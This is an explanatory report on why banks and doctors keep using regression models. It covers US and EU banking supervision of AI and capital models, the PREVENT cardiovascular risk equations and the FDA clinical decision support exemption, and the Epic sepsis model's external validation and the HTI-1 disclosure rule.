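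In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that examiners had already begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these conversations, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new term for AI, and the framework covers lending decisions among other uses. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) explains that the April principles apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is more relevant to generative or agentic ones. An ordinary boosted credit model therefore remains under SR 26-2, alongside the scorecard.

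The OCC also suggests that banks rate AI uses by the consequences of a failure and by how much they let the system do on its own, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that explainability is one of several factors in this rating and that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. An examiner who follows the framework has little reason to object to a lending model merely because it is not a regression.

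### Permission for capital models in the European Union

European supervisors have more formal power over some credit models because these models determine how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. The rules fix the requirement for each type of loan under the standardised approach, while a bank with permission to use the internal ratings-based approach calculates it using its own estimates of the probability of default.

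The Basel formula uses the bank's estimated probability of default to calculate what share of similar loans would default in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. For ordinary consumer loans with a 2% probability of default, that share is 12.3%. The bank should cover the expected 2% from its income, which leaves 10.3%. If it loses 45% of the amount owed on each default, it needs capital of 0.45 × 10.3%, or about 4.64% of the loan, which is €464 on a loan of €10,000.

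A model that separates borrowers better can reduce this figure even if it predicts the same number of defaults overall. Suppose the bank's new model assigns half of these borrowers a 1% probability of default and the other half 3%. The formula requires €366 for each of the safer loans and €502 for each of the riskier ones, an average of €434. The bank saves about 6% because the requirement rises more slowly as the estimated risk increases.

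A bank has a financial reason to want a more accurate model, but also to want one that understates risk. It needs the supervisor's permission before it uses its own estimates, and again before it makes a material change to the model. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, the bank must normally show that it has used a broadly similar rating system for at least three years, and that the ratings play an essential part in its lending and risk management. A statistical model must predict well, have no material bias, and rest on data that represent the bank's actual borrowers. Staff must complement the model with their own judgement.

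The regulation also requires documentation that allows third parties, such as auditors and supervisors, to understand how a loan received its grade and to reproduce the result. Senior managers must have a good understanding of the system's design and operation, and the estimates must be "plausible and intuitive". None of these conditions mentions regression, and a boosted model can also be reproducible, but a bank may struggle to show that the model's thousands of end points are plausible and intuitive.

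Bücker and colleagues quote EBA guidelines that banks should choose inputs using both statistical evidence and the views of business experts on why each input ought to predict risk. A lending manager can go through a scorecard line by line and object to a bin that makes no sense. With a boosted model, the manager can comment on the inputs and on charts of their average effects, but may miss an odd interaction that affects only a few borrowers.

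In November 2021 the EBA consulted banks on machine learning in these capital models. It recommended that they avoid unnecessary complexity, such as very many inputs, unstructured data where conventional data would work as well, or elaborate methods where simpler ones give similar results. The EBA kept to this approach in its follow-up report of August 2023, when banks still made only limited use of machine learning in capital models.

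The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. Under the guide, a bank should be able to explain a machine learning model adequately, and the model's performance should justify its complexity. The guide sets out how the central bank interprets binding rules and is not itself law, but a bank that needs the central bank's permission has good reason to treat it as binding. CRA regards the guide as the closest European equivalent of the American guidance, but slightly overstates the guide's legal status by describing the expectations in it as carrying the force of binding regulation.

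These European texts come closest to stating a preference for simple models. They allow a boosted model, but the bank must show that the improvement justifies the added complexity, which a bank applying with a regression does not have to do. If two models rank borrowers almost equally well, the simpler one is therefore safer to submit for approval.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority takes a broader approach in its statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the remaining risk. The statement applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements, but covers all their models, including those used only for lending. Banks should examine complex models more closely, and for AI models they can consider how easy the model is to interpret and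 explain. As in the United States, a flexible model can comply if the bank does more work.

### What the capital savings are worth

Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó, economists at the Bank of Spain, tried to compare the benefits of machine learning with its supervisory cost. In 2020 they identified up to 13 factors in the validation process for capital models that could raise this cost, including the difficulty of interpreting a model. They rated six types of model on these factors, weighting each factor according to what the bank would use the model for and how much risk the supervisor would tolerate. They then compared each model's supervisory cost with its gain in accuracy on a public dataset of credit defaults.

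The earlier research they reviewed had found gains of up to 20% in classifying defaults. However, they measure cost as a rating based on chosen weights, not as an amount in euros. The rating can help a supervisor decide which models deserve more attention, but it cannot show whether a particular bank would save or lose money by switching models.

Their 2021 study came closer to estimating the financial benefits. It used anonymised data from a large Spanish bank and compared ordinary logistic regression with a version that drops weak inputs (Lasso), a single decision tree, a combination of many trees (random forest), a popular form of gradient boosting (XGBoost) and neural networks. The researchers varied the number of borrowers and inputs to separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of a better model. Machine learning beat ordinary regression in ranking and calibration, although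 the most complex models did not always predict best. Using XGBoost instead of Lasso would have reduced the bank's capital requirement by 12.4% to 17%.

A bank with €1 billion of the 2% loans described above must hold about €46 million of capital against them, so a reduction of that size would free roughly €6 million to €8 million. The bank's gain is only what it saves by replacing that capital with cheaper funding. If capital costs 10 percentage points a year more than other funding, the saving is about €600,000 to €800,000 a year, which would pay for a few specialists but perhaps not for a long approval process. A bank with €50 billion of such loans would save 50 times as much, while its validation costs would rise far less, so large banks are likely to switch first.

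The study covers only one bank, and newer rules limit the savings. Since 2025 the EU has been phasing in a floor under the total capital requirement, and in 2030 the floor will reach 72.5% of the standardised figure. The standard weight for many consumer loans is 75%, so a bank that held only such loans would need at least about €435 of capital per €10,000 lent. In the example above, the new model brought the average down to €434, so further improvements would save such a bank no capital, although they could still help it avoid bad loans.

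### Why banks stay with regression

Surveys of AI in finance give only a rough idea of which models banks use. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of responding firms already used AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because other companies had developed it. These figures do not show how many lending decisions still depend on regression, because the respondents included insurers and other financial firms, and the survey counted uses of AI rather than scorecards. The European Central Bank's workshops, described at the start, do not show this either.

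Bücker and colleagues list three reasons specialists give for keeping regression: auditors know how to interpret it, regular monitoring is simple, and a bank can easily break down a score to explain a refusal. Only the last corresponds directly to a legal right of applicants. Regulators require monitoring but do not require it to be simple, and auditors' familiarity with a method is not a legal standard. The same researchers argue that explanation techniques can make machine-learning models about as understandable as scorecards.

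Examiners' habits can still matter as much as the written rules. If a bank expects an examiner to ask ten questions about a regression and a hundred about a boosted model, it has a reason to choose the regression, even if the examiner would eventually accept both. Davis Polk's description of how examiners applied SR 11-7 suggests that such expectations were reasonable. Banks may take years to change their expectations, because they will want to see how examiners behave before relying on a promise of no criticism.

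Some of the caution comes from inside the banks. CRA reports that banks blame slow adoption of AI on poor data, a shortage of skilled staff, budgets, dependence on a few suppliers and inadequate tools, as well as on uncertain regulation. It adds that the pace may reflect how much risk a bank's board is willing to take. These explanations cover AI in general, including chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about credit scores.

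The work of getting a replacement approved would be an obstacle even if examiners had no preference. Under SR 11-7, a bank had to validate material changes and was expected to test an adjusted model alongside the original to see whether it performed better. In the EU, a material change to a capital model also needs the supervisor's permission. Because the bank must use the same ratings in its lending, a new lending score can trigger that process. The slow move to SCHUFA's new score, described earlier, shows that even a simpler replacement can face this obstacle. A bank that already had permission for a boosted model would face much the same delay if it wanted to return to regression.

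## Heart disease risk equations and the American exemption for reviewable software

A bank that wants to replace a credit model may need years of preparation and a supervisor's permission. American doctors got a new equation for deciding who should take a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when cardiology associations recommended it in a March 2026 guideline. Both the old and new equations are regressions, and no law has required the use of either.

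Doctors need such equations because the benefit of a preventive drug depends on the patient's risk. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes. It would prevent five among 100 people with a ten-year risk of 20%, but only one among 100 people with a ten-year risk of 4%, although all 100 would take the pills and might have side effects.

### From Framingham to PREVENT

The first widely used equations came from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. American cholesterol guidelines later recommended the study's ten-year score for coronary heart disease. *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023) lists the score's limits: it was based only on White participants from one area, predicted only coronary disease, and left out diabetes.

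A broader Framingham equation, whose coefficients appear in Virtua's *Cardiovascular Disease (10-year risk)*, shows how these early models worked. It uses Cox regression, which David Cox published in 1972 for outcomes that happen at different times. Like logistic regression, it adds up weighted inputs, but the sum describes how quickly events occur. A male non-smoker whose sum is average has a ten-year risk of 1 − 0.88936, or 11.1%. Smoking multiplies the rate of events by 1.92, so his risk would be 1 − 0.88936^1.92, or 20.2%, if he smoked.

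*2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Assessment of Cardiovascular Risk* (Goff, 2013) introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations for the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (AHA). The developers combined five long-running studies with 24,626 participants, 4,288 of them Black. They added stroke to the predicted outcome and diabetes to the inputs, and fitted separate equations for Black and White men and women. The equations began to overestimate risk as smoking declined, cholesterol levels fell and more people took blood pressure drugs.

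The AHA published their successor, PREVENT, in 2023. Its developers used 46 datasets covering 6.6 million adults aged 30 to 79, about half to build the equations and half to test them. Some of the data came from research studies such as Framingham, but the data for most of the adults came from electronic medical records.

AHA's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline and adopted PREVENT. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the new risk categories, which are lower than the old ones:

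| Category | Ten-year risk, Pooled Cohort Equations (2018) | Ten-year risk, PREVENT (2026) | Advice on statins in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 5% | Below 3% | Mainly lifestyle advice, but a statin is reasonable for some people with high cholesterol or high 30-year risk |
| Borderline | 5% to under 7.5% | 3% to under 5% | Reasonable after discussion with the patient |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to under 20% | 5% to under 10% | Start at least a moderate-intensity statin |
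| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

The thresholds had to fall because PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the old equations'. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), about as many adults have a risk of at least 3% under PREVENT as had a risk of at least 5% under the old equations. Even so, ACC's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more adults now qualify for a statin. The largest increase is among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a raised 30-year risk. Much of the increase therefore probably comes from the new rule about 30-year risk, which could have been used with any type of model.

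### One patient's risk

PREVENT is a set of logistic regressions. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, publishes the coefficients. The equation for a woman's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke has 20 numbers: a constant, eleven weights for her characteristics, and eight for interactions between them.

PREVENT has two weights for kidney function so that its effect can change at a filtration rate of 60, the threshold for kidney disease. For a 55-year-old woman, a fall from 90 to 75 multiplies the odds of a heart attack or stroke by 1.04, while a fall from 60 to 45 multiplies them by 1.63. Most of the interactions in PREVENT involve age. Diabetes, for example, multiplies a woman's odds by 3.7 at 35, by 2.3 at 55 and by 1.4 at 75. PREVENT's developers kept these interactions because earlier research had established them, whereas SCHUFA removed interactions because consumers found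 them confusing.

RDocumentation's *preventr*, which describes free software for the equations, includes a test patient, a 50-year-old woman with diabetes. Her systolic blood pressure is 160 despite medication. Her total cholesterol is 200 mg/dL, of which 45 is HDL, the protective kind. She doesn't smoke or take a statin, and her kidney filtration rate is 90.

The equation uses cholesterol in mmol/L, so the code in *Calculate AHA PREVENT Risk* multiplies her values by 0.02586, which gives 1.16 for HDL and 4.01 for the rest. The developers also subtracted a reference value from each measurement. For blood pressure, the reference is 130 and the unit is 20 points, so her reading of 160 contributes 0.359 × (160 − 130) / 20, or 0.54.

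| Term | Her value | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −3.82 |
| Age | 50 | −0.36 |
| Cholesterol other than HDL | 4.01 | +0.06 |
| HDL cholesterol | 1.16 | +0.07 |
| Blood pressure | 160 | +0.54 |
| Diabetes | Yes | +0.83 |
| Blood pressure medication | Yes | +0.23 |
| Medication and blood pressure together | – | −0.06 |
| Age and diabetes together | – | +0.12 |
| Age and blood pressure together | – | +0.08 |
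| Age and cholesterol together | – | +0.02 |
| Total | | −2.29 |

Log-odds of −2.29 give a risk of 9.2%, which matches the software's result and puts her in the intermediate category. Because people over 40 with diabetes benefit from statins even at lower risk, her doctor would probably suggest one regardless of the estimate, but use the estimate to decide how strong it should be. Without diabetes, her log-odds would be −3.25 and her risk 3.7%, in the borderline category, where the decision depends more on her preferences.

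A doctor can follow every line of this table and still wrongly conclude that medication raises the patient's risk. The equation would give a lower figure, 7.9%, if she had the same blood pressure without taking pills. People who need pills have often had high blood pressure for years, and the coefficient for medication reflects that history. The *American Heart Association PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions* therefore warns doctors against changing the inputs to estimate a treatment's effect.

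Doctors can also easily use the wrong equation. The software calculates the same woman's risk of any cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, as 14.7%. Doctors use that figure for decisions about mild high blood pressure, where the threshold is 7.5%. A doctor who looked it up in the statin table by mistake would put her in the high category and might prescribe a stronger drug than she needs. The AHA's online calculator shows the broader figure by default.

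### What PREVENT improved

The developers tested the equations on 3.3 million people in 21 datasets not used to build them. They measured how well the equations ranked people by risk using the C-statistic, a version of the AUC for studies that follow people over time. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* reports a median C-statistic for all cardiovascular disease of 0.794 in women and 0.757 in men.

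The calibration slope is 1 when observed risk rises in step with predicted risk. The median slopes across datasets were 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men, so a difference of 10 percentage points in men's predicted risk typically corresponded to a difference of 9.4 points in observed risk. In a quarter of the datasets, the slope was 0.81 or lower.

PREVENT's main advantage over the older Pooled Cohort Equations is calibration. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* compares the two in 298,276 patients. Both ranked patients by risk about equally well, but the Pooled Cohort Equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's estimates were much closer to the actual risk. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, found that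 PREVENT improved both ranking and calibration, but they tested only predictions of death.

Before building PREVENT, its developers decided to leave out race. They regard race as a social category and worried that doctors would take a coefficient for it as evidence of a biological difference. One optional version instead includes a measure of deprivation in the patient's postal area. Because removing race could lead the equations to underestimate risk in groups with more heart disease, the developers checked calibration among Black participants. The slope was 1.11, which is reasonably close to 1, though the range around it was wide. They caution that PREVENT may underestimate risk in people of South Asian descent. Although readers can see from the formula that race is omitted, checking whether its predictions are right for each group requires data on who later fell ill.

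### Reasons for regression that owe nothing to law

PREVENT's developers considered machine learning but chose regression for scientific and practical reasons rather than legal ones. Khan and colleagues explain that they wanted to use established risk factors whose effects, including interactions with age, researchers already understood. They argue that in that situation regression predicts as well as machine learning and also shows directly how strongly each factor is associated with disease. They thought a compact model might be easier to introduce in clinics. They would consider machine learning for a future model with many risk factors and unknown interactions.

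The developers had data on millions of patients, so a shortage of data was not the reason either. The choice of inputs mattered more. The equation for heart attack and stroke needs only ten facts about a patient, most of which a doctor already has after a routine visit and a blood test. The developers left out heart scans and several blood tests, partly because of cost and partly because doctors do not order them for everyone. They left out family history partly because clinics record it inconsistently. With so few inputs, all of them well studied, a boosted model has fewer unknown patterns to find. This does not settle whether it would have predicted better, but the developers' argument is plausible for these inputs. It would be much weaker for a model that used a patient's entire medical record.

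Publishing the formula also lets outsiders use it without the developer's help. The AHA asks health systems to accept its terms before sharing its code with them, but independent programmers have written their own from the published coefficients. *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations* (Neuen, Major and colleagues) tested PREVENT and its European counterpart, SCORE2, on 6.4 million people. Outsiders could run the same tests on a boosted model released as a file, but they could not follow its calculations in a journal article.

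Researchers can also adapt a printed formula to another country. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested three heart risk equations on almost 80,000 people in China. The Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated men's risk by 34.9%, while PREVENT underestimated it by 29.4%. Even China-PAR, which was developed in China, overestimated women's risk by 48.2%. The researchers therefore recalibrated all three. An analyst can shift all of a boosted model's predictions as easily as change a regression's constant, but regression has a clearer advantage when the individual weights need to change, because a study of moderate size has enough data to estimate 20 numbers but not thousands.

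Ease of calculation matters less than it once did. PREVENT has 100 sets of coefficients across its outcomes, time spans, sexes and optional inputs, so doctors use a web page or their records system to calculate risk. Either could run a model with 500 decision trees just as quickly.

### How common regression is, and what researchers should report

Regression dominated research on heart disease prediction for decades. A 2016 review by Damen and colleagues covered 363 published models for the general population, and more than four in five used regression, most often Cox regression. The review includes only articles published up to 2013, before machine learning became common in medicine, so it doesn't show what share of newer models use regression.

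A regression is easy to publish and check, but the same review shows that researchers often fail to do one or the other. For 92 of the 363 models, they had left out information that a doctor would need to calculate a patient's risk. Independent researchers had tested only 70 of the 363.

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, has 27 items that apply equally to regression and machine learning. Authors should describe their data, inputs, missing values and modelling steps, and report calibration as well as ranking. They should also say how they dealt with fairness and whether others can obtain the data and code. Under one item, they should provide the full model in a form that lets other people make predictions for new patients, such as a formula, code or an online interface, and state any restrictions on its use. A boosted model can satisfy this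 item if the developer releases the model file. The guideline is not law, but medical journals can require authors to follow it.

*Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models* (Khan, Greenland and colleagues, 2026) sets out how cardiologists should judge new tools, including those that use AI. Under these criteria, developers should compare a new tool with the best established equation, show that it changes predictions enough to affect treatment, and check that doctors routinely measure its inputs. The same criteria apply to every method, but they favour whatever doctors already use, which in heart disease prevention is a regression.

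### The exemption for software that a doctor can review

American law gives developers a further reason to keep medical software easy to review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some of this software in December 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient, is not a device if it meets four criteria:

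1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

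The first criterion excludes many neural networks from the exemption because they analyse data such as medical scans. A regression that analysed the same scans would also be a device. Only the fourth criterion concerns how well the health professional, rather than the patient or the regulator, can understand the software.

FDA (2026) published its current interpretation on 29 January, replacing a version issued on 6 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. Its recommendations fit PREVENT well, but a boosted model could follow most of them too:

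| What the developer should provide | PREVENT | A boosted model with the same ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | Prevention in adults aged 30 to 79 without cardiovascular disease | The same |
| Inputs, how to obtain them and why they matter | Routine facts and measurements | The same |
| Plain-language account of the method, data and test results | Already published | The developer would have to write one |
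| Relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data | The calculator gives no estimate if a required input is missing | The developer could program the same check |

The FDA lists both "statistical modeling" and "AI/ML techniques" as examples of methods that a developer might describe. It asks for adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary. A company can therefore keep its exact formula secret if it explains enough about the inputs, method and evidence.

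### Urgent decisions and single answers

The FDA considers the fourth criterion unmet when a professional must decide urgently, because they are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The agency is also concerned that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Software that warns of a stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, even if it uses a three-line formula.

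According to the National Law Review, the first January version still treated urgency in at least one place as a reason to fail the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. The FDA's correction of 29 January removed a reference to urgent decisions, but several examples in the corrected version still cite the third and fourth criteria together.

The third criterion poses a different problem for risk scores, because the FDA reads it as covering software that gives professionals several options, such as a list of possible treatments, but not software that gives one specific answer. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

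Two of the examples in this group are risk scores. One predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain. The other estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA would enforce the device rules if the first score predicted an event within 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance. It would also enforce them for a score that used near-real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or the hospital stay and to guide emergency care.

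PREVENT closely resembles the first example, so the FDA would probably choose not to enforce its rules against a calculator for doctors. This would not be an exemption, and the agency could change its policy without asking Congress. The policy does not cover software for patients, which remains subject to the FDA's other policies. The AHA describes its calculator as a tool for clinicians.

### Whether a boosted model could qualify

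The FDA's most useful example here is a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained an algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The software uses the radiologist's written findings, not the image, and the doctor has time to consider its advice. It still fails the fourth criterion because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and test data for doctors to judge whether the results apply to their patients, and does not show which variables most influenced the recommendation.

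A developer could correct all three problems without replacing the algorithm. For the woman in the worked example, the developer of a boosted model could list the same ten inputs, report the model's calibration for women her age, and use Shapley values to show that diabetes and blood pressure raised her risk the most. A logistic regression would fail for the same reasons as the mammogram program if its developer withheld the same information.

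On a stricter reading of the act, which refers to the basis of the recommendation, a doctor who sees only Shapley values has not reviewed the real basis. This reading has some support in the FDA's advice that doctors should be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient.

But the stricter reading would also exclude PREVENT. A doctor can see that PREVENT adds 0.83 for diabetes but cannot tell from the formula whether 0.83 is right. To judge that, the doctor must rely on the data and test results, as with a boosted model. The FDA's recommendations are mostly about that evidence and do not require a doctor to be able to repeat the calculation. A well-documented boosted model with ten familiar inputs could therefore probably qualify. One with 500 inputs would be less likely to, because the FDA also wants developers to avoid overloading doctors with information and to use inputs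 whose meaning doctors understand.

### How much the exemption favours regression

Software that fails a criterion can still be sold as a device, but its developer may need FDA clearance or approval. This usually means showing that the software is safe and effective or substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Neither route requires an interpretable model. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina using neural networks whose calculations no doctor could follow from the pixels to the result.

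The exemption therefore makes reviewable software cheaper to sell without prohibiting other software. A small company with a regression can describe its inputs and evidence in a few pages and avoid the cost of a device application. With a boosted model, it would have to write more, perhaps test whether doctors understand the explanations, and accept a greater risk that the FDA would disagree that the software qualifies. This gives companies an incentive to use regression, particularly if they have no regulatory department.

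The 2016 exemption cannot explain how regression became the standard in heart disease prevention, because Framingham and the Pooled Cohort Equations both came before it. PREVENT came afterwards, but its developers gave scientific and practical reasons for choosing regression, and the AHA did not need to sell a product. The incentive created by the exemption should matter more to companies that sell prediction software to hospitals. But the exemption depends on what the doctor can review, and separate certification rules for health record software determine what some of these companies must disclose.

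## The Epic sepsis model, a regression that users could not inspect

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before a patient is obviously ill. The software recalculates the score, a number from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a set threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

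*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the Epic model as a penalised logistic regression. This method penalises large coefficients, which pulls them towards zero and makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The resulting formula has the same form as PREVENT's, so Epic could have published its coefficients in a table.

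Epic kept its sepsis model proprietary, much as SCHUFA had treated its weights as trade secrets. The company said in 2021 that administrators at client hospitals could look up the formula and inputs on their own systems. But a nurse who receives an alert is unlikely to have an administrator's access, and researchers elsewhere could not calculate the score for their own patients. There was also little independent evidence about the model's accuracy.

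### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, in June 2021. It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

The researchers counted a stay as a sepsis case if it met either of two definitions. One was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition for tracking sepsis, which requires both failing organs and treatment for a serious infection. The other was a diagnosis code for sepsis together with measured signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of each other. By this standard, patients developed sepsis in 7% of stays.

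Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers found 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of guessing. They also counted how many stays the model flagged at a threshold of 6:

| | Score reached 6 | Score stayed below 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight flagged stays, 843 in total, involved sepsis. In most of these, doctors had given antibiotics on time. In the other 183, antibiotics were late, so the model caught one such case for every 38 stays it flagged.

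### Why Epic's figures were higher

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The company objected that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A hospital can choose a different threshold, which would change every number in the table above except the totals for sepsis and no sepsis. The AUC would stay the same because it does not depend on a threshold.

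In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid. These codes record what doctors eventually diagnosed but are a poor guide to when the patient became ill. A model can do well against them by recognising patients doctors are already treating.

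Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made this more likely. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 14:00. If evaluators accept any alert before 14:00, they credit the model with nearly two hours' warning, although the doctor acted first.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's first version. The lowest figure, slightly worse than guessing, came from a test that left out scores calculated after doctors had recognised sepsis.

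A readable formula would have helped with one of these problems. A doctor who saw that antibiotics raised the score could have objected that it partly reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. But the formula would not have shown that the AUC at Michigan was 0.63, or that Epic had measured success against billing codes. Hospitals also needed the test results and an account of how Epic had obtained them. Most people who relied on the score had neither the formula nor an independent test.

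Secrecy also limited who could test the model. The Michigan researchers could test it without the formula because their hospital's software had calculated the scores, which they compared with what happened to the patients. Researchers at a hospital with different software could not do this, whereas anyone with suitable data can test PREVENT.

### Results at other hospitals

Later studies of the first version found similar problems outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught too few sepsis cases to be useful in the two Texas departments studied.

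A study of nine hospitals in one network helps explain why the results varied so much. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The model therefore tended to be least reliable at the hospitals that most needed its warnings. Patients with cancer or several illnesses often have abnormal test results for reasons other than sepsis, which probably makes sepsis harder to distinguish.

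### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that replaced the regression with gradient boosting, addressed the earlier criticisms of its method, and let each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. The health systems had switched their alerts to the new version, but the software still calculated the old score in the background. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. For each version and health system, the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

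| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Penalised logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
| AUC, lowest to highest of the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7%–14% | 13%–26% |

The new version was better on every measure at every site. The comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing regression with boosting, because Epic had changed several things at once and all four systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients before using it. A regression with the same improvements might have narrowed the gap.

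The new version still produces many false alarms, though the rate depends on whether one counts patients or scores. At Michigan, about one flagged patient in eight developed sepsis at some point during the stay. But the typical patient there received 93 scores, and only one in 69 scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis began. The first figure is useful to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while the second matters more if a nurse is expected to hurry to the bedside after each alert.

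Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the new version in the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and the AUC of 0.82 there does not include them.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases differed widely between hospitals. It was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory, the system in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 25 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A doctor could not find the right threshold by reading the model, even if it were a short formula, so each hospital has to find it in its own data.

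By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version for live predictions, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Transparency rules probably don't explain why organisations kept the first version, since users could not inspect it either. Some hospitals may have put off switching because it requires them to adjust the new model to their own records and set new thresholds.

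### The federal list of disclosures

In January 2024 the federal government published a rule, HTI-1, that required developers to disclose more about such models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies records software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and about 96% of hospitals have it. ONC could therefore reach most hospitals by setting conditions for a few software companies.

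From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to show users 31 "source attributes", as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. These are facts about the tool, which the industry compares to a nutrition label and often calls a "model card". They fall into these main groups:

| Subject | What users had to be able to find out |
|---|---|
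| Origin and output | Who developed the tool, who paid for it, and what its output means |
| Purpose | Which patients and users it is for, and what part it should play in a decision |
| Limits | Known risks and unsuitable uses |
| Development | Which patients the training data covered, and whether characteristics such as race or age were inputs |
| Fairness | How the developer tried to prevent biased results |
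| Validation | Who tested the tool outside the original data, where, and on which patients |
| Performance | How accurate and fair the tool was in those tests |
| Upkeep | How the developer monitors and updates it |

Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied, but they did not have to commission an independent test. A developer without outside validation could state that the information was not available, which would have been a useful warning to a hospital in 2018.

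HTI-1 applied to models that derive relationships from training data and use them to make predictions or recommendations. This included both fitted logistic regressions and boosted models, so American developers did not face the uncertainty over whether the EU's AI Act covers regression. The second version of Epic's model was not a regression, and it was running in hundreds of hospitals while the rule applied. This is evidence that developers could comply without using regression.

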